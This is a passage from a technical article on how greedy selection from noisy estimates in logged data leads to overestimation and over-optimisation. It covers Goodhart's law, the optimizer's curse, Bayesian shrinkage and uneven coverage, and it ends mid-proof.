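# Over-optimising an estimated reward when choosing actions from logged data

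## Choosing an action from a fixed record of past results

Many decisions rely on a fixed record of past results. A hospital may have to choose a course of action from its files, or a shop from its sales history, without first trying the alternatives. The usual method is to estimate from the record how good each option is and choose the one with the highest estimate. The estimate then serves as a proxy, which the decision-maker maximises in place of the outcome that matters. This often works, but under some conditions searching harder for the highest estimate leads to a worse action than a more cautious search would have found. This effect is called over-optimisation, and it belongs to a wider family of failures known as Goodhart's law.

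*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives clinical treatment, product recommendation and online education as fields where learning from records makes sense. People are part of the system in all three, so an accurate simulator is hard to build, and experiments on real patients or students can do harm. Records of normal operations already exist, and learning from them does not require changing how anyone makes decisions.

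Suppose a clinic has used three treatments for one kind of back pain and must now choose one for all its patients. A treatment succeeds if the patient is free of pain after six weeks. The last column below shows information the clinic wants but does not have.

| Treatment | Patients | Successes | Estimated success rate | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 120 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 40 | 22 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
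| C | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

If the clinic follows the estimates, it makes C its standard treatment, and 45 patients in 100 recover when 60 could have. Such a record doesn't take much bad luck, since a treatment with a true success rate of 0.45 succeeds in at least three of four patients about 24% of the time.

### Terms and notation

The clinic's problem is a bandit, a one-step decision problem with several actions, or "arms", each with an unknown average reward. The true reward $r_a$ is the average outcome that action $a$ would produce. The log is the fixed record of past actions and the rewards that followed. It holds $n_a$ observations of action $a$, and their average reward is the estimated mean $\hat r_a$. For treatment C, $n_C = 4$, $\hat r_C = 0.75$ and $r_C = 0.45$.

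The logging policy $\mu$ is the rule, possibly random, that chose the actions in the log, and $\mu(a)$ is the probability it gave to action $a$. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) models each logged action as an independent draw from $\mu$, and each reward as the true mean plus independent noise. This independence assumption rules out a kind of bias that can occur in real logs. If the clinic's doctors gave C only to patients they privately expected to recover, $\hat r_C$ would be too high however many patients received it. Any problems that appear in the model therefore arise even without such bias.

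Greedy selection means choosing the action with the highest estimate, with no allowance for uncertainty:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \hat r_a .$$

If $a^*$ is the action with the highest true reward, the regret of the greedy choice is $r_{a^*} - r_{\hat a}$, which comes to $0.60 - 0.45 = 0.15$ for the clinic. (In work on repeated decisions "regret" usually means a sum of such losses over many rounds. Chen and colleagues call the one-off quantity a suboptimality gap.)

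A real clinic would want to treat different patients differently. In a contextual bandit, the decision-maker sees a description $x$ of the situation before each choice, such as the patient's age and the severity of the pain. A policy $\pi$ assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to each situation. Its true value $V(\pi)$ is the average reward from following it, and $\hat V(\pi)$ is an estimate of that value from the log. Greedy selection now picks the policy with the highest $\hat V(\pi)$. A policy can be any rule for choosing actions, so there are usually far more policies to compare than actions.

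Coverage is how well the log represents the actions that a given policy would take. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, measure it with a coefficient $C^*$, the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes an action in some situation and how often that pairing turns up in the logged data. In a plain bandit this reduces to

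$$C^* = \frac{1}{\mu(a^*)} .$$

If treatment A is the best and the clinic's doctors chose it four times in five, then $C^* = 1.25$. If the best treatment were instead C, which they chose once in sixty times, $C^*$ would be 60. The lowest possible value is 1, which occurs when the log comes from an expert who always took the best action. Because $C^*$ depends only on how often the best action was chosen, it can be low even when the log contains very little data on the other actions, as the clinic's does.

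### Why further trials would help

An online learner chooses an action, sees the reward and chooses again. If the clinic worked this way, it might trust its estimate of 0.75 and give C to the next 40 patients. If 18 of them recovered, as expected from the true rate, the estimate would fall to 21 successes in 44, or about 0.48, and the clinic would go back to A. About six fewer patients would have recovered than if all 40 had received A. Under a fixed protocol, nobody revisits the estimate, so about 15 fewer patients in every hundred recover for as long as the protocol stands.

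Online methods deliberately overestimate rewards because later trials can correct the error. Chen and colleagues describe the standard rule, which adds to each estimate a bonus that shrinks as $n_a$ grows, so that rarely tried actions look better than their records. If an estimate is too high, the next few trials reveal the mistake. An estimate that is too low is more dangerous online, because the learner may abandon a good action and never collect the data that would correct it. Offline, no further trials can correct an overestimate, so the corresponding rule subtracts the bonus instead, ranking actions by a lower confidence bound.

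### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England around 1970, when the Bank found what looked like a stable statistical relation between the quantity of money, incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this relation as one argument for giving up direct controls on credit. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls that it broke down within a couple of years. Similar relations failed in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and the worst failure was almost always in the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. Goodhart turned this into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a July 1975 conference in Sydney. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the proceedings, identifies his paper "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" as the first to refer to Goodhart's law.

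Goodhart's law originally stated that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. The best-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces this version through Keith Hoskin to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

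Goodhart's own explanation for the British case was largely that people changed what they did. Banks free of the old controls competed for deposits with higher interest rates, and the quantity of money stopped meaning what it had meant before. Later writers have used the law for a good deal more than this, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort the uses into four:

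- Regressional: selecting on a noisy proxy also selects for the noise, so the winner's true value falls short of its proxy value.
- Extremal: selection reaches cases unlike those in which the proxy tracked the goal, and the relation fails there.
- Causal: the decision-maker's own intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal.
- Adversarial: other agents, with goals of their own, exploit the proxy or the decision-maker's reliance on it.

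Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the regressional and extremal variants need only selection. These are the variants that matter for a log, because a log does not change when someone uses it, so no bank or patient recorded in it can respond to the clinic's new protocol. The causal variant also matters little under the model above. Prescribing a treatment is an intervention, but the log already records the results of the same intervention, made independently of how each patient was going to fare. The adversarial variant does arise if somebody tampered with the record beforehand, as when a shop's log contains reviews that a supplier paid for, but that is a problem of whether the data can be trusted and needs other remedies.

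### Overestimation and over-optimisation

Discussions of Goodhart's law often conflate overestimation with over-optimisation. Overestimation means that the chosen action's true reward is lower than the estimate used to select it, by $\hat r_{\hat a} - r_{\hat a}$. Over-optimisation means that a less aggressive choice would have given a higher true reward. This second claim compares the true rewards of two choices, not their estimates.

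The clinic has both problems. It overestimates C by 0.30, and if it had considered only treatments with at least 20 recorded patients, it would have chosen A and done better by 0.15. If the true success rate of C were 0.65 instead, the clinic would still overestimate C, by 0.10, and still be disappointed. But C would then be the best treatment, and the 20-patient rule would have lowered the clinic's success rate by 0.05. Adding a treatment to the list can also lead to a worse choice when the clinic overestimates nothing. Suppose A has a true rate of 0.65 but, by chance, an estimate of 0.60, while a fourth treatment, D, has a true rate and an estimate of 0.62. A clinic that had considered only A would switch to D once D was added, and do worse by 0.03.

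A short piece of algebra shows how the two quantities connect. Add and subtract the winning estimate in the definition of regret:

$$r_{a^*} - r_{\hat a} = (\hat r_{\hat a} - r_{\hat a}) - (\hat r_{\hat a} - r_{a^*}) .$$

Regret is the overestimation of the chosen action minus the amount by which the winning estimate exceeds the best true reward. In the clinic's original case this is $0.30 - 0.15 = 0.15$. If every estimate were too high by the same 0.10, the two terms would cancel and the greedy choice would be perfect. So it is unequal error that does the damage. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a bound of this kind for any proxy whatever:

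$$r_{a^*} - r_{\hat a} \le \min_a\,(r_{a^*} - \hat r_a) + \max_a\,(\hat r_a - r_a) .$$

The first term is small if at least one good action has a fair estimate, but the second is small only if no action has a large overestimate. Underestimates are therefore fairly harmless as long as one good action isn't underestimated, while a single large overestimate for any action can cause large regret.

A single log is little evidence about a decision rule, since any sensible rule will sometimes do badly on an unlucky log. Useful claims are about averages over all the logs that the logging policy might have produced. Two such averages, the estimated reward of the chosen action and its true reward, can be plotted against selection pressure, which is how hard the decision-maker maximises the proxy. Overestimation is the gap between the two curves, and over-optimisation is any stretch where average true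 reward falls as selection pressure increases. The gap can widen while average true reward is still rising, in which case maximising harder is still the right choice, provided nobody treats the estimate as a forecast.

Formal work on Goodhart's law makes a similar distinction. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal and strong when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi add a benign form. They select cases whose proxy value passes a threshold and study how the goal changes among those cases as the threshold rises. In the benign form, the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected cases shrinks to zero, but the goal still rises towards its maximum. This happens, for instance, when the goal and the proxy's error both follow bell curves and the goal varies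 more than the error. In the strong form, the goal falls to its minimum. In their example, the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve, and large errors tend to occur when the goal is low. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a catastrophic case within the strong form, in which the expected goal falls without limit.

The benign form fits the popular wording of the law poorly. The measure is no longer a good one, in the sense that it no longer separates better from worse among the top-scoring options, yet pursuing it has only helped. These results also describe the limit as a threshold rises forever. A clinic with three treatments is nowhere near that limit, and over-optimisation, as used here, requires only that the true reward drops at some point as the pressure increases.

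### Measuring selection pressure

The simplest measure of how strongly a choice optimises the estimated reward is the number of candidates compared. For the clinic, this is the number of treatments on the list. For a language model whose answers are ranked by a learned score, it is the number of answers sampled. Majka and El-Mhamdi use a threshold instead, as do Manheim and Garrabrant. The two measures are closely related, because taking the best of 100 candidates is roughly like admitting only the top 1%.

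With contexts, the corresponding measure is the size of the policy class, the set of policies the search can choose from. Three treatments give three policies if every patient must get the same one, but $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ if the clinic sorts patients into ten types and can treat each type differently. The standard guarantee that all the estimates are accurate at once, which Jiang and Xie carry over from supervised learning, depends on the logarithm of this number. The logarithm rises only from about 1.1 to about 11, so the guarantee weakens much more slowly than the number of policies grows.

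Many searches improve one policy by small adjustments, without listing candidates. The natural measure of optimisation pressure is then the number of steps, and stopping early is the cautious choice. When the decision-maker subtracts a penalty from the estimate, for uncertainty or for distance from the logged behaviour, weakening the penalty increases the pressure on the raw estimate. Buckman and colleagues control the strength of such a penalty with a parameter $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, where 0 gives the greedy rule.

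These measures are not interchangeable, and a count of candidates can be very misleading when the log is uneven. Adding treatment C to the clinic's list raises the count by one, but so would adding a treatment with 500 patients on file, whose estimate is very unlikely to be far wrong.

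## Why the best-looking action is overestimated

In the simplest model of a noisy estimate, each action's estimate is its true reward plus an independent error:

$$\hat r_a = r_a + \varepsilon_a .$$

The error averages zero, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning $E[\hat r_a \mid r_a] = r_a$. One example is the average of $n$ independent observations, whose error has variance $\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance of a single observation. Manheim and Garrabrant use this model, with a normally distributed error, to define regressional Goodhart. They call it the most fundamental of their four variants because it occurs with every inexact measure.

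If the decision-maker picks an action before looking at the log, the estimate for that action is right on average. Greedy selection picks the action with the highest estimate, so it favours actions whose rewards are overestimated. Suppose two actions have the same true reward, and each estimate is equally likely to be one unit too high or one unit too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and greedy selection then picks an action with an estimate that is too high. Both estimates are too low the other 25% of the time, so the estimate for the chosen action is half a unit too high on average.

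The amount of overestimation depends on whether the two errors are independent. If they always agree, the winning estimate is too low as often as it is too high, so there is no overestimation on average. If they always disagree, one estimate is always too high and wins, so the overestimation is one unit. Real logs often contain some shared error, as when a mild winter speeds recovery under every treatment.

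### The optimizer's curse

This example comes from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), which named the effect. Someone who always takes the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. Economists had long known of a similar effect, the winner's curse. When several firms bid for a contract, the lowest bidder is probably the one that most underestimated the cost, and may well lose money on the job. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) gives another name for the effect, "post-decision surprise", and describes it as a case of regression to the mean.

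Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a proof that takes one line. Hold the true rewards fixed, and let $a^*$ be the best action and $\hat a$ the greedy choice. Then

$$\hat r_{\hat a} - r_{\hat a} \;\ge\; \hat r_{\hat a} - r_{a^*} \;\ge\; \hat r_{a^*} - r_{a^*} .$$

The first inequality holds because no action has a higher true reward than $a^*$, and the second because no action has a higher estimate than $\hat a$. The right-hand side averages zero over all the logs that might have occurred, because $a^*$ does not depend on the log and its estimate is unbiased. The average overestimation on the left is therefore at least zero, and it is above zero if any other action ever gets a higher estimate than $a^*$. The proof only requires the estimates to be unbiased, so their errors can be correlated, differ in size from action to action, and follow any distribution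 with a mean.

Regret equals overestimation minus the middle term. That term is at least zero on average, so average regret cannot exceed average overestimation when the estimates are unbiased.

That is only an upper limit on regret, which can be far lower. If all the actions have the same true reward, regret is zero, but overestimation is still considerable. For independent normal errors, Smith and Winkler give the average overestimation as 0.56 standard deviations of the error for two actions, 0.85 for three, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. Each figure is the average value of the largest of that many random errors. If one estimate falls below $x$ with probability $F(x)$, all $N$ fall below it with probability $F(x)^N$, which shrinks as $N$ grows, so the largest estimate tends to be higher when there are more actions.

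Smith and Winkler also spread three true values apart, to $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$, keeping the error's standard deviation at 1. Their original figures for this case contained a simulation mistake, and their 2007 correction raises the average disappointment at $\Delta = 1$ from 0.22 to 0.54. The mistaken figures match the winning estimate minus the best true value, the middle term above. Subtracting them from the corrected figures therefore gives the average regret.

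| Spacing Δ | Chance of choosing the best | Average overestimation | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (all equal) | 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| 1.2 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| 2.0 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

Overestimation falls steadily as the difference between the options' true values grows. Regret first rises and then falls, because mistakes between near-equal options lose little reward and mistakes between very different ones are rare. The first row has the most overestimation but is the only row with no regret, so a decision-maker who measured only overestimation would wrongly think it the worst case.

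### More candidates

In the equal-reward example, a longer list of actions adds only noise, but longer lists usually contain better actions too. Suppose each true reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each estimate adds an independent normal error with mean 0 and variance 1. The variances add, so the estimates have variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The largest of $N$ standard normal draws averages about 1.54 for $N = 10$, 2.51 for $N = 100$ and 3.24 for $N = 1{,}000$. Multiplying these averages by 1.41 gives the average value of the highest estimate.

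On average, the winner's true reward is half its estimate, because reward and error contribute equally to the spread of the estimates. Neyman (2023), in *How much do you believe your results*, illustrates this with two thousand imaginary trials of health interventions, using the same two variances. An intervention that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2, and the other 2 points are expected error.

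| Candidates | Winner's estimate | Winner's true reward | Overestimation | Best true reward on the list | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 0.95 |

The overestimation more than doubles between 10 candidates and 1,000, but so does the true reward of the chosen action. Regret also grows, but only because each row compares the chosen action with the best one on a longer list. Choosing the action with the highest estimated reward from 1,000 candidates instead of 10 raises the true reward by 1.20 on average. There is therefore no over-optimisation here, and considering fewer candidates to reduce the overestimation would lead to a worse action on average.

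More noise doesn't reverse this. If the true rewards have variance $\tau^2$ and the errors $s^2$, and $e_N$ is the average largest of $N$ standard normal draws, the winner's true reward exceeds the mean by

$$e_N \, \frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2 + s^2}}$$

on average. A larger $s^2$ makes the whole expression smaller, but it still increases with $N$. With an error standard deviation of 3, the winner of 1,000 has an average estimate of about 10.2 and a true reward of only about 1.0, which is a huge overestimate and still better than a random pick.

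The same numbers apply to a clinic that compares ten treatments with 25 patients each. Suppose true success rates vary around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10. One patient's outcome has a variance of about 0.25, so an average over 25 patients has an error variance of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The best-looking treatment will have an observed success rate of about 0.72 and a true success rate of about 0.61. With a hundred treatments, these rates are 0.85 and 0.68.

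Each extra treatment in this comparison has its own 25 patients. If the same 250 patients had been spread over 50 treatments, five to each, the winner's true rate would average about 0.59 instead of 0.61. That drop comes from having less data on every treatment, and a clinic that already has the log cannot undo it by ignoring some treatments at random.

### Correcting the forecast

A forecast of the winner's true reward can be put right with Bayes' rule. This requires a prior, meaning a probability distribution for the true rewards before anyone looks at the log. Take a normal prior with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and a normal error with variance $\sigma^2/n$. When two quantities are jointly normal, the expected value of one given the other follows a straight line, whose slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the known quantity. The covariance of $r_a$ and $\hat r_a$ is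 $\tau^2$, because the error is independent of the reward. The variance of $\hat r_a$ is $\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n$. Hence

$$E[r_a \mid \hat r_a] = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}\,(\hat r_a - m) .$$

This is the posterior mean. It keeps only a fraction of the distance between the estimate and the prior mean, an adjustment statisticians call shrinkage. Senn (2008) describes the same quantity as an average of the prior mean and the data mean, each weighted by its precision (the reciprocal of its variance). For the clinic with 25 patients per treatment, the fraction is $0.01/(0.01 + 0.01) = 0.5$, so a winning estimate of 0.72 becomes a forecast of 0.61. With 100 patients per treatment, the fraction would be 0.8.

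The formula has no term for the number of candidates, but it still tends to correct the winner of a longer list by more, because that winner tends to lie further above $m$ and the same fraction therefore removes more. The formula applies to every action, selected or not, and raises estimates that lie below $m$. Smith and Winkler explain the correction in terms of conditioning. The original estimates are unbiased given the true rewards, which the decision-maker doesn't know, while the posterior means are unbiased given the estimates the decision-maker has. Those estimates already determine which action wins, so learning that an action came first adds no information.

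Smith and Winkler recommend using the posterior mean to choose actions as well as to forecast their rewards. Whether this changes the choice depends on the fraction. If all actions share the same prior, noise variance and $n$, the fraction is the same positive number for all of them, and shrinkage moves every estimate towards $m$ without changing the order. The action with the highest estimate then has the highest expected true reward given the log. Greedy selection is therefore at least as good on average as any other rule that uses the same information, although the winning estimate is still too high on average.

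The prior need not be normal for this. As long as the errors are normal with the same known variance, the posterior mean rises with the estimate under any common prior that allows more than one value of the reward. Its slope is the remaining variance of the true reward divided by the error variance, which is positive. (With heavy-tailed errors this can fail, and a very high estimate can be worse news than a moderately high one.)

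A decision-maker with no prior can instead split the log, choose an action with one half and evaluate it with the other. The second half played no part in the selection, so its estimate of the winner is unbiased. However, choosing with less data leads to a worse choice on average. If the clinic with ten treatments chose using half its patients, the winner's true success rate would average about 0.59, against 0.61 with all of them.

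Many published analyses skip the correction. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, surveyed 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from a policy learned from data. All but two estimated the gain with a model that predicted outcomes under other decisions. Bastani and colleagues tested this method by simulating the placement of refugees in cities so that no policy could beat random assignment. The method still reported employment gains of around 60%.

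Splitting the data would not have fixed these analyses. A model that predicts outcomes from personal characteristics usually has systematic errors, and a policy search can exploit them even when the evaluation model is trained on separate data. Bastani and colleagues note that plain averages avoid this problem when a single treatment is chosen for everyone from a finite set.

### Should the curse change the decision?

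*The optimizer's curse* (Gelman, 2026) argues that the curse affects the forecast, not the decisions. Its example is a decision tree in which the decision-maker is randomly placed in one of several groups, or strata, and then picks the better-looking of two options. This has the form of a contextual bandit with two actions. Adding up the winning estimates overstates the value of the whole tree, even when there are many strata. If the two options are equally good everywhere and their errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the winner is overestimated by 0.56 on average in each stratum, so the average over a thousand strata is also 0.56 too high.

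Others think the curse should change what people choose. Much of this debate has taken place among people who compare charities by estimated benefit per dollar. Muehlhauser (2011) brought Smith and Winkler's remedy to that audience in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Some readers asked in the comments whether the remedy ever changes a decision. One answer was that it can when the evidence is stronger for some options than for others, because an option with a high but unreliable estimate may drop below one with a slightly lower but more reliable estimate.

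*The best cause will disappoint you* (2026) simulated a choice among imaginary charities. The true benefits all came from the same distribution, but the estimates for some charities had errors four times as spread out as those for the others. Greedy selection, which picks the highest estimate, chose one of these poorly measured charities 93% of the time, usually wrongly. Ignoring that group nearly doubled the average number of lives saved.

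These results are consistent with Gelman's. The shrinkage formula preserves the order of the estimates when it shrinks them all by the same fraction, but it can change the order when sample counts, and therefore the fractions, differ. How often real decisions resemble the first case is still disputed, but the second view seems stronger because existing practice nearly always has more data behind it than the alternatives. Suppose thousands of patients have shown that a clinic's current treatment succeeds 65% of the time, and the best of ten new treatments, each tried on 25 patients, has an observed success rate of 72%. The greedy rule switches to the new treatment, but the corrected forecast for that treatment is 61%, so the clinic should keep its current one, even though the greedy rule ranked the ten new treatments in the right order.

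Overestimation also matters when a decision depends on the size of the reward as well as the ranking of the actions. A clinic may have to decide whether a new treatment is worth its price, and a bidder in an auction has to decide how much to bid. A bidder who trusts the winning estimate overpays when that estimate is too high.

A commenter on *How much do you believe your results* argued that the best charities are so much better than the average one that ordinary measurement error hardly matters. If true rewards have ten times the standard deviation of the errors, the formula does give a fraction of 0.99, so shrinkage is negligible. Neyman replied that the standard error is itself uncertain in messy real-world studies. The objection has some force for a log of independent observations, because the error variance is proportional to $1/n$, but the two variances should still be checked before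 assuming that shrinkage is negligible.

### What the correction needs

The correction depends on accurate values of $m$, $\tau^2$ and $\sigma^2$. The variation among observations of the same action gives an estimate of $\sigma^2$. If the log covers many actions, the average of their estimated rewards approximates $m$, and the variance of those estimates approximates $\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n$. Subtracting $\sigma^2/n$ then gives an estimate of $\tau^2$. Hierarchical Bayes, one of the two remedies that Gelman and two co-authors tested in 2007, likewise treats the actions' rewards as draws from a common distribution and learns that distribution from the data.

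This works poorly for short lists. In the ten-treatment clinic, the estimates have a true variance of 0.02, but a variance computed from only ten of them has a standard error of about 0.009, nearly as large as the 0.01 the clinic is trying to find. With a thousand treatments, the standard error would be below 0.001. Past decisions of the same kind can also supply a prior. Companies that run many A/B tests (randomised comparisons of product versions) have many past decisions to draw on. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shrinkage method for such tests.

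The data needed for the Bayesian remedy may not always exist. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), by a former research analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, accepts the remedy for organisations with long records of both forecasts and measured results, but most charitable programmes have no such record. People then treat all outcomes as equally likely or rely on intuition, and Coverage Critic objects that neither deserves the authority of a calculation. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, had argued for intuitive adjustments, saying that a formal prior leaves out most of what a person knows. In practice GiveWell applies a kind of shrinkage based on judgement, multiplying the measured benefit of treating children for parasitic worms by 0.13 because the evidence rests largely on follow-ups to one study.

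A wrong prior does limited damage when all actions share it and have the same $n$. The same positive factor then shrinks every estimate, which keeps their order, so the greedy choice is still the best one and only the forecast is wrong. Suppose the clinic with ten treatments believes that true success rates have a standard deviation of 0.20, when it is really 0.10. The clinic shrinks too little and forecasts about 0.67 for a winner that will deliver 0.61. If it believes the standard deviation is 0.05, it shrinks too much and forecasts about 0.54.

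A wrong prior can change which drug the clinic chooses if the clinic gives different drugs different priors. Suppose it expects new drugs to succeed 40% of the time and established ones 50%, with 25 patients on each and a fraction of 0.5 for both. A new drug with an estimate of 0.70 then has a posterior mean of 0.55, and an established drug with an estimate of 0.62 has a posterior mean of 0.56, so the clinic chooses the established drug. If new drugs are actually as good as established ones on average, the new drug's expected success rate is 0.60, which is 0.04 higher than the established drug's. The clinic would have done better to rank the uncorrected estimates.

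## How uneven data makes the greedy choice worse

When every action has the same prior and the same number of observations, the winning estimate is too high, but no other choice would do better on average. When the numbers of observations differ, another choice can do better. Suppose the true rewards of two actions are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each observation adds normal noise with variance 1. The log holds 100 observations of the first action, with an average reward of 1.0, and one observation of the second, with a reward of 1.6. The posterior mean is the average observed reward multiplied by $n/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of observations, which gives 0.99 for the first action and 0.80 for the second. Greedy selection picks the second action, whose expected reward is 0.19 lower than the first's.

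The second arm still has about a 40% chance of being the better one. But switching to it raises the reward on average only if its single reward exceeds 1.98, and greedy selection switches at anything above 1.0. About 16% of single rewards fall between 1.0 and 1.98. If the first arm's record stays as it is and the second arm's reward varies at random, greedy selection gets an average reward of 0.97, ignoring the second arm gets 0.99, and choosing the arm with the higher posterior mean gets 1.02.

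The greedy choice therefore goes wrong because it ranks unequally reliable raw averages, not because it takes a maximum. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) supports this with simulated problems drawn from a prior. Choosing greedily among estimates adjusted for the prior did better on average than also subtracting a margin for uncertainty.

The clinic in the opening example made the same mistake. The greedy rule ranked treatment C first only because it gave C's average over four patients as much weight as A's average over 200. If true success rates vary around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the posterior means are about 0.59 for A and 0.53 for both B and C.

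### One good arm and many rare ones

Rashidinejad and colleagues illustrate the failure with a bandit in which the best arm always gives a reward of 1/2 and accounts for most of the log. Every other arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise, so its true mean reward is 1/4. If the log contains only one observation of such an arm, and that observation is a 1, the arm looks twice as good as the best one.

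They describe this case only in words, but it is easy to calculate how the damage grows with the length of the list. Let there be $K$ poor arms with one observation each. All of them show 0 with probability $0.75^K$. Greedy selection then picks the good arm, whose estimate and true reward are both 1/2. Otherwise at least one poor arm shows a 1, and greedy selection picks an arm with an estimate of 1 and a true reward of 1/4. The average estimate of the chosen arm is therefore

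$$0.5 \cdot 0.75^K + 1 \cdot (1 - 0.75^K) = 1 - 0.5 \cdot 0.75^K ,$$

and its average true reward is

$$0.5 \cdot 0.75^K + 0.25 \cdot (1 - 0.75^K) = 0.25 + 0.25 \cdot 0.75^K .$$

| Poor arms on the list (K) | Chance of choosing a poor arm | Average proxy value | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.438 |
| 5 | 0.763 | 0.881 | 0.309 |
| 10 | 0.944 | 0.972 | 0.264 |

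This is over-optimisation in the strict sense, because every arm added to the list lowers the average true reward of the choice. Someone who saw only the proxy would think the longer search was working very well.

This is still regressional Goodhart, because all the estimates are unbiased and the log contains every arm. When every arm had the same number of observations, selecting for noise made the decision-maker's forecast inaccurate but didn't lead to a poor choice. Here only the poor arms' estimates are noisy. Any estimate above 1/2 must therefore belong to a poor arm, so the greedy choice is a poor arm whenever such an estimate occurs.

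Having many candidates does little harm if each has enough data. Suppose the log held 20 observations of each of the ten poor arms, and ties went to the good arm. Each poor arm would then beat the good one only if it gave a reward at least 11 times out of 20, which happens about 0.4% of the time. Greedy selection would choose a poor arm in about 4% of logs instead of 94%, and the average true reward would be 0.49.

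Of ten poor arms with one observation each, two or three will typically show a reward of 1 and the rest 0. Their pooled average of about 0.25 suggests that arms of this kind are worse than the one that reliably gives 1/2. Greedy selection doesn't use this information because it estimates each arm's reward only from that arm's own data.

Buckman and colleagues give a more extreme example with 1,000 arms, each paying 1 or 0. The first has a mean of 0.99 and 10,000 observations. The other 999 have a mean of 0.01 and one observation each. The first arm's estimate is below 1 unless it paid all 10,000 times, which has a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-44}$. Any other arm that paid on its single trial has an estimate of 1, and the probability that none did is about $4 \times 10^{-5}$. Greedy selection therefore almost always picks an arm with a mean of 0.01 and loses 0.98 in expected reward,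 although the right choice is obvious from the data. The same calculation as before gives an average true reward of $0.01 + 0.98 \cdot 0.99^K$ with $K$ poor arms. This average is about 0.90 with ten poor arms and does not fall to about 0.5 until there are 69.

### When a larger log does not help

More observations of the good arm would change nothing in these examples, because its estimate is already close to the truth. Rashidinejad and colleagues show more generally that for any $\epsilon$ below 0.3 and any log size $N \ge 500$, there is a bandit where the greedy choice has an average regret of at least $\epsilon$, even though the logging policy chooses the best arm with probability at least 10/11. In that bandit $C^* \le 1.1$, so by the usual measure of coverage the log is nearly as good as one from an expert.

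Their proof uses a different bandit from the one above. It has $N^3$ arms, which is 125 million for a log of 500 records. The best arm always pays $2\epsilon$, and each of the others pays either $2.1\epsilon$ or nothing on each pull, with equal probability. About one record in eleven belongs to these other arms. They are so numerous that hardly any appears twice, so the estimate for each one that appears is either 0 or $2.1\epsilon$. If 20 or more of them appear in the log, at least one is nearly certain to have an estimate of $2.1\epsilon$, just above the best arm's $2\epsilon$. The greedy choice then has a true reward of $1.05\epsilon$ and a regret of $0.95\epsilon$. Starting with a slightly larger $\epsilon$ makes up the shortfall.

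The bandit in the proposition depends on the size of the log, and a log ten times as long requires a thousand times as many arms to produce the same loss. The proposition therefore does not imply that greedy selection keeps failing on one fixed bandit as records accumulate. If the logging policy gives every arm some fixed positive probability, all the estimates eventually become accurate. Suppose the logging policy in the earlier example chose each of ten poor arms 1% of the time. With 100 records, there would be about one observation of each poor arm, and greedy selection would lose about 0.24. With 2,000 records, there would be about 20 observations of each, and the loss would be about 0.01.

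Chen and colleagues show that uneven data can mislead the greedy choice even with only two arms. In their example, the arms have true rewards of 1 and 0, with normal noise of variance 1, and the log holds $N-1$ observations of the good arm and one of the bad arm. The good arm's estimate is below 1 half the time, and the bad arm's single reward is above 1 at least 15% of the time, so the average regret is at least $0.5 \times 0.15 = 0.075$ for every $N$. The exact figure is 0.24 when $N = 2$ and falls only to about 0.16 as $N$ grows. However, this result depends on the bad arm's share of the log shrinking as the log gets longer.

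The loss persists if the list of actions keeps growing or if new records keep covering the same few actions. A shop that adds products every week may always have some with only one or two recorded sales, however long it has kept records. A clinic whose doctors settled on one treatment years ago will learn nothing more about the alternatives from another year of records.

### Why one overestimate is enough

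The examples share a structure that Buckman and colleagues capture in their Theorem 1, the bound on regret from the first section, which holds for policies as well as single actions. To prove it, take any action $a$ and add and subtract two estimates, that of $a$ and that of the greedy choice:

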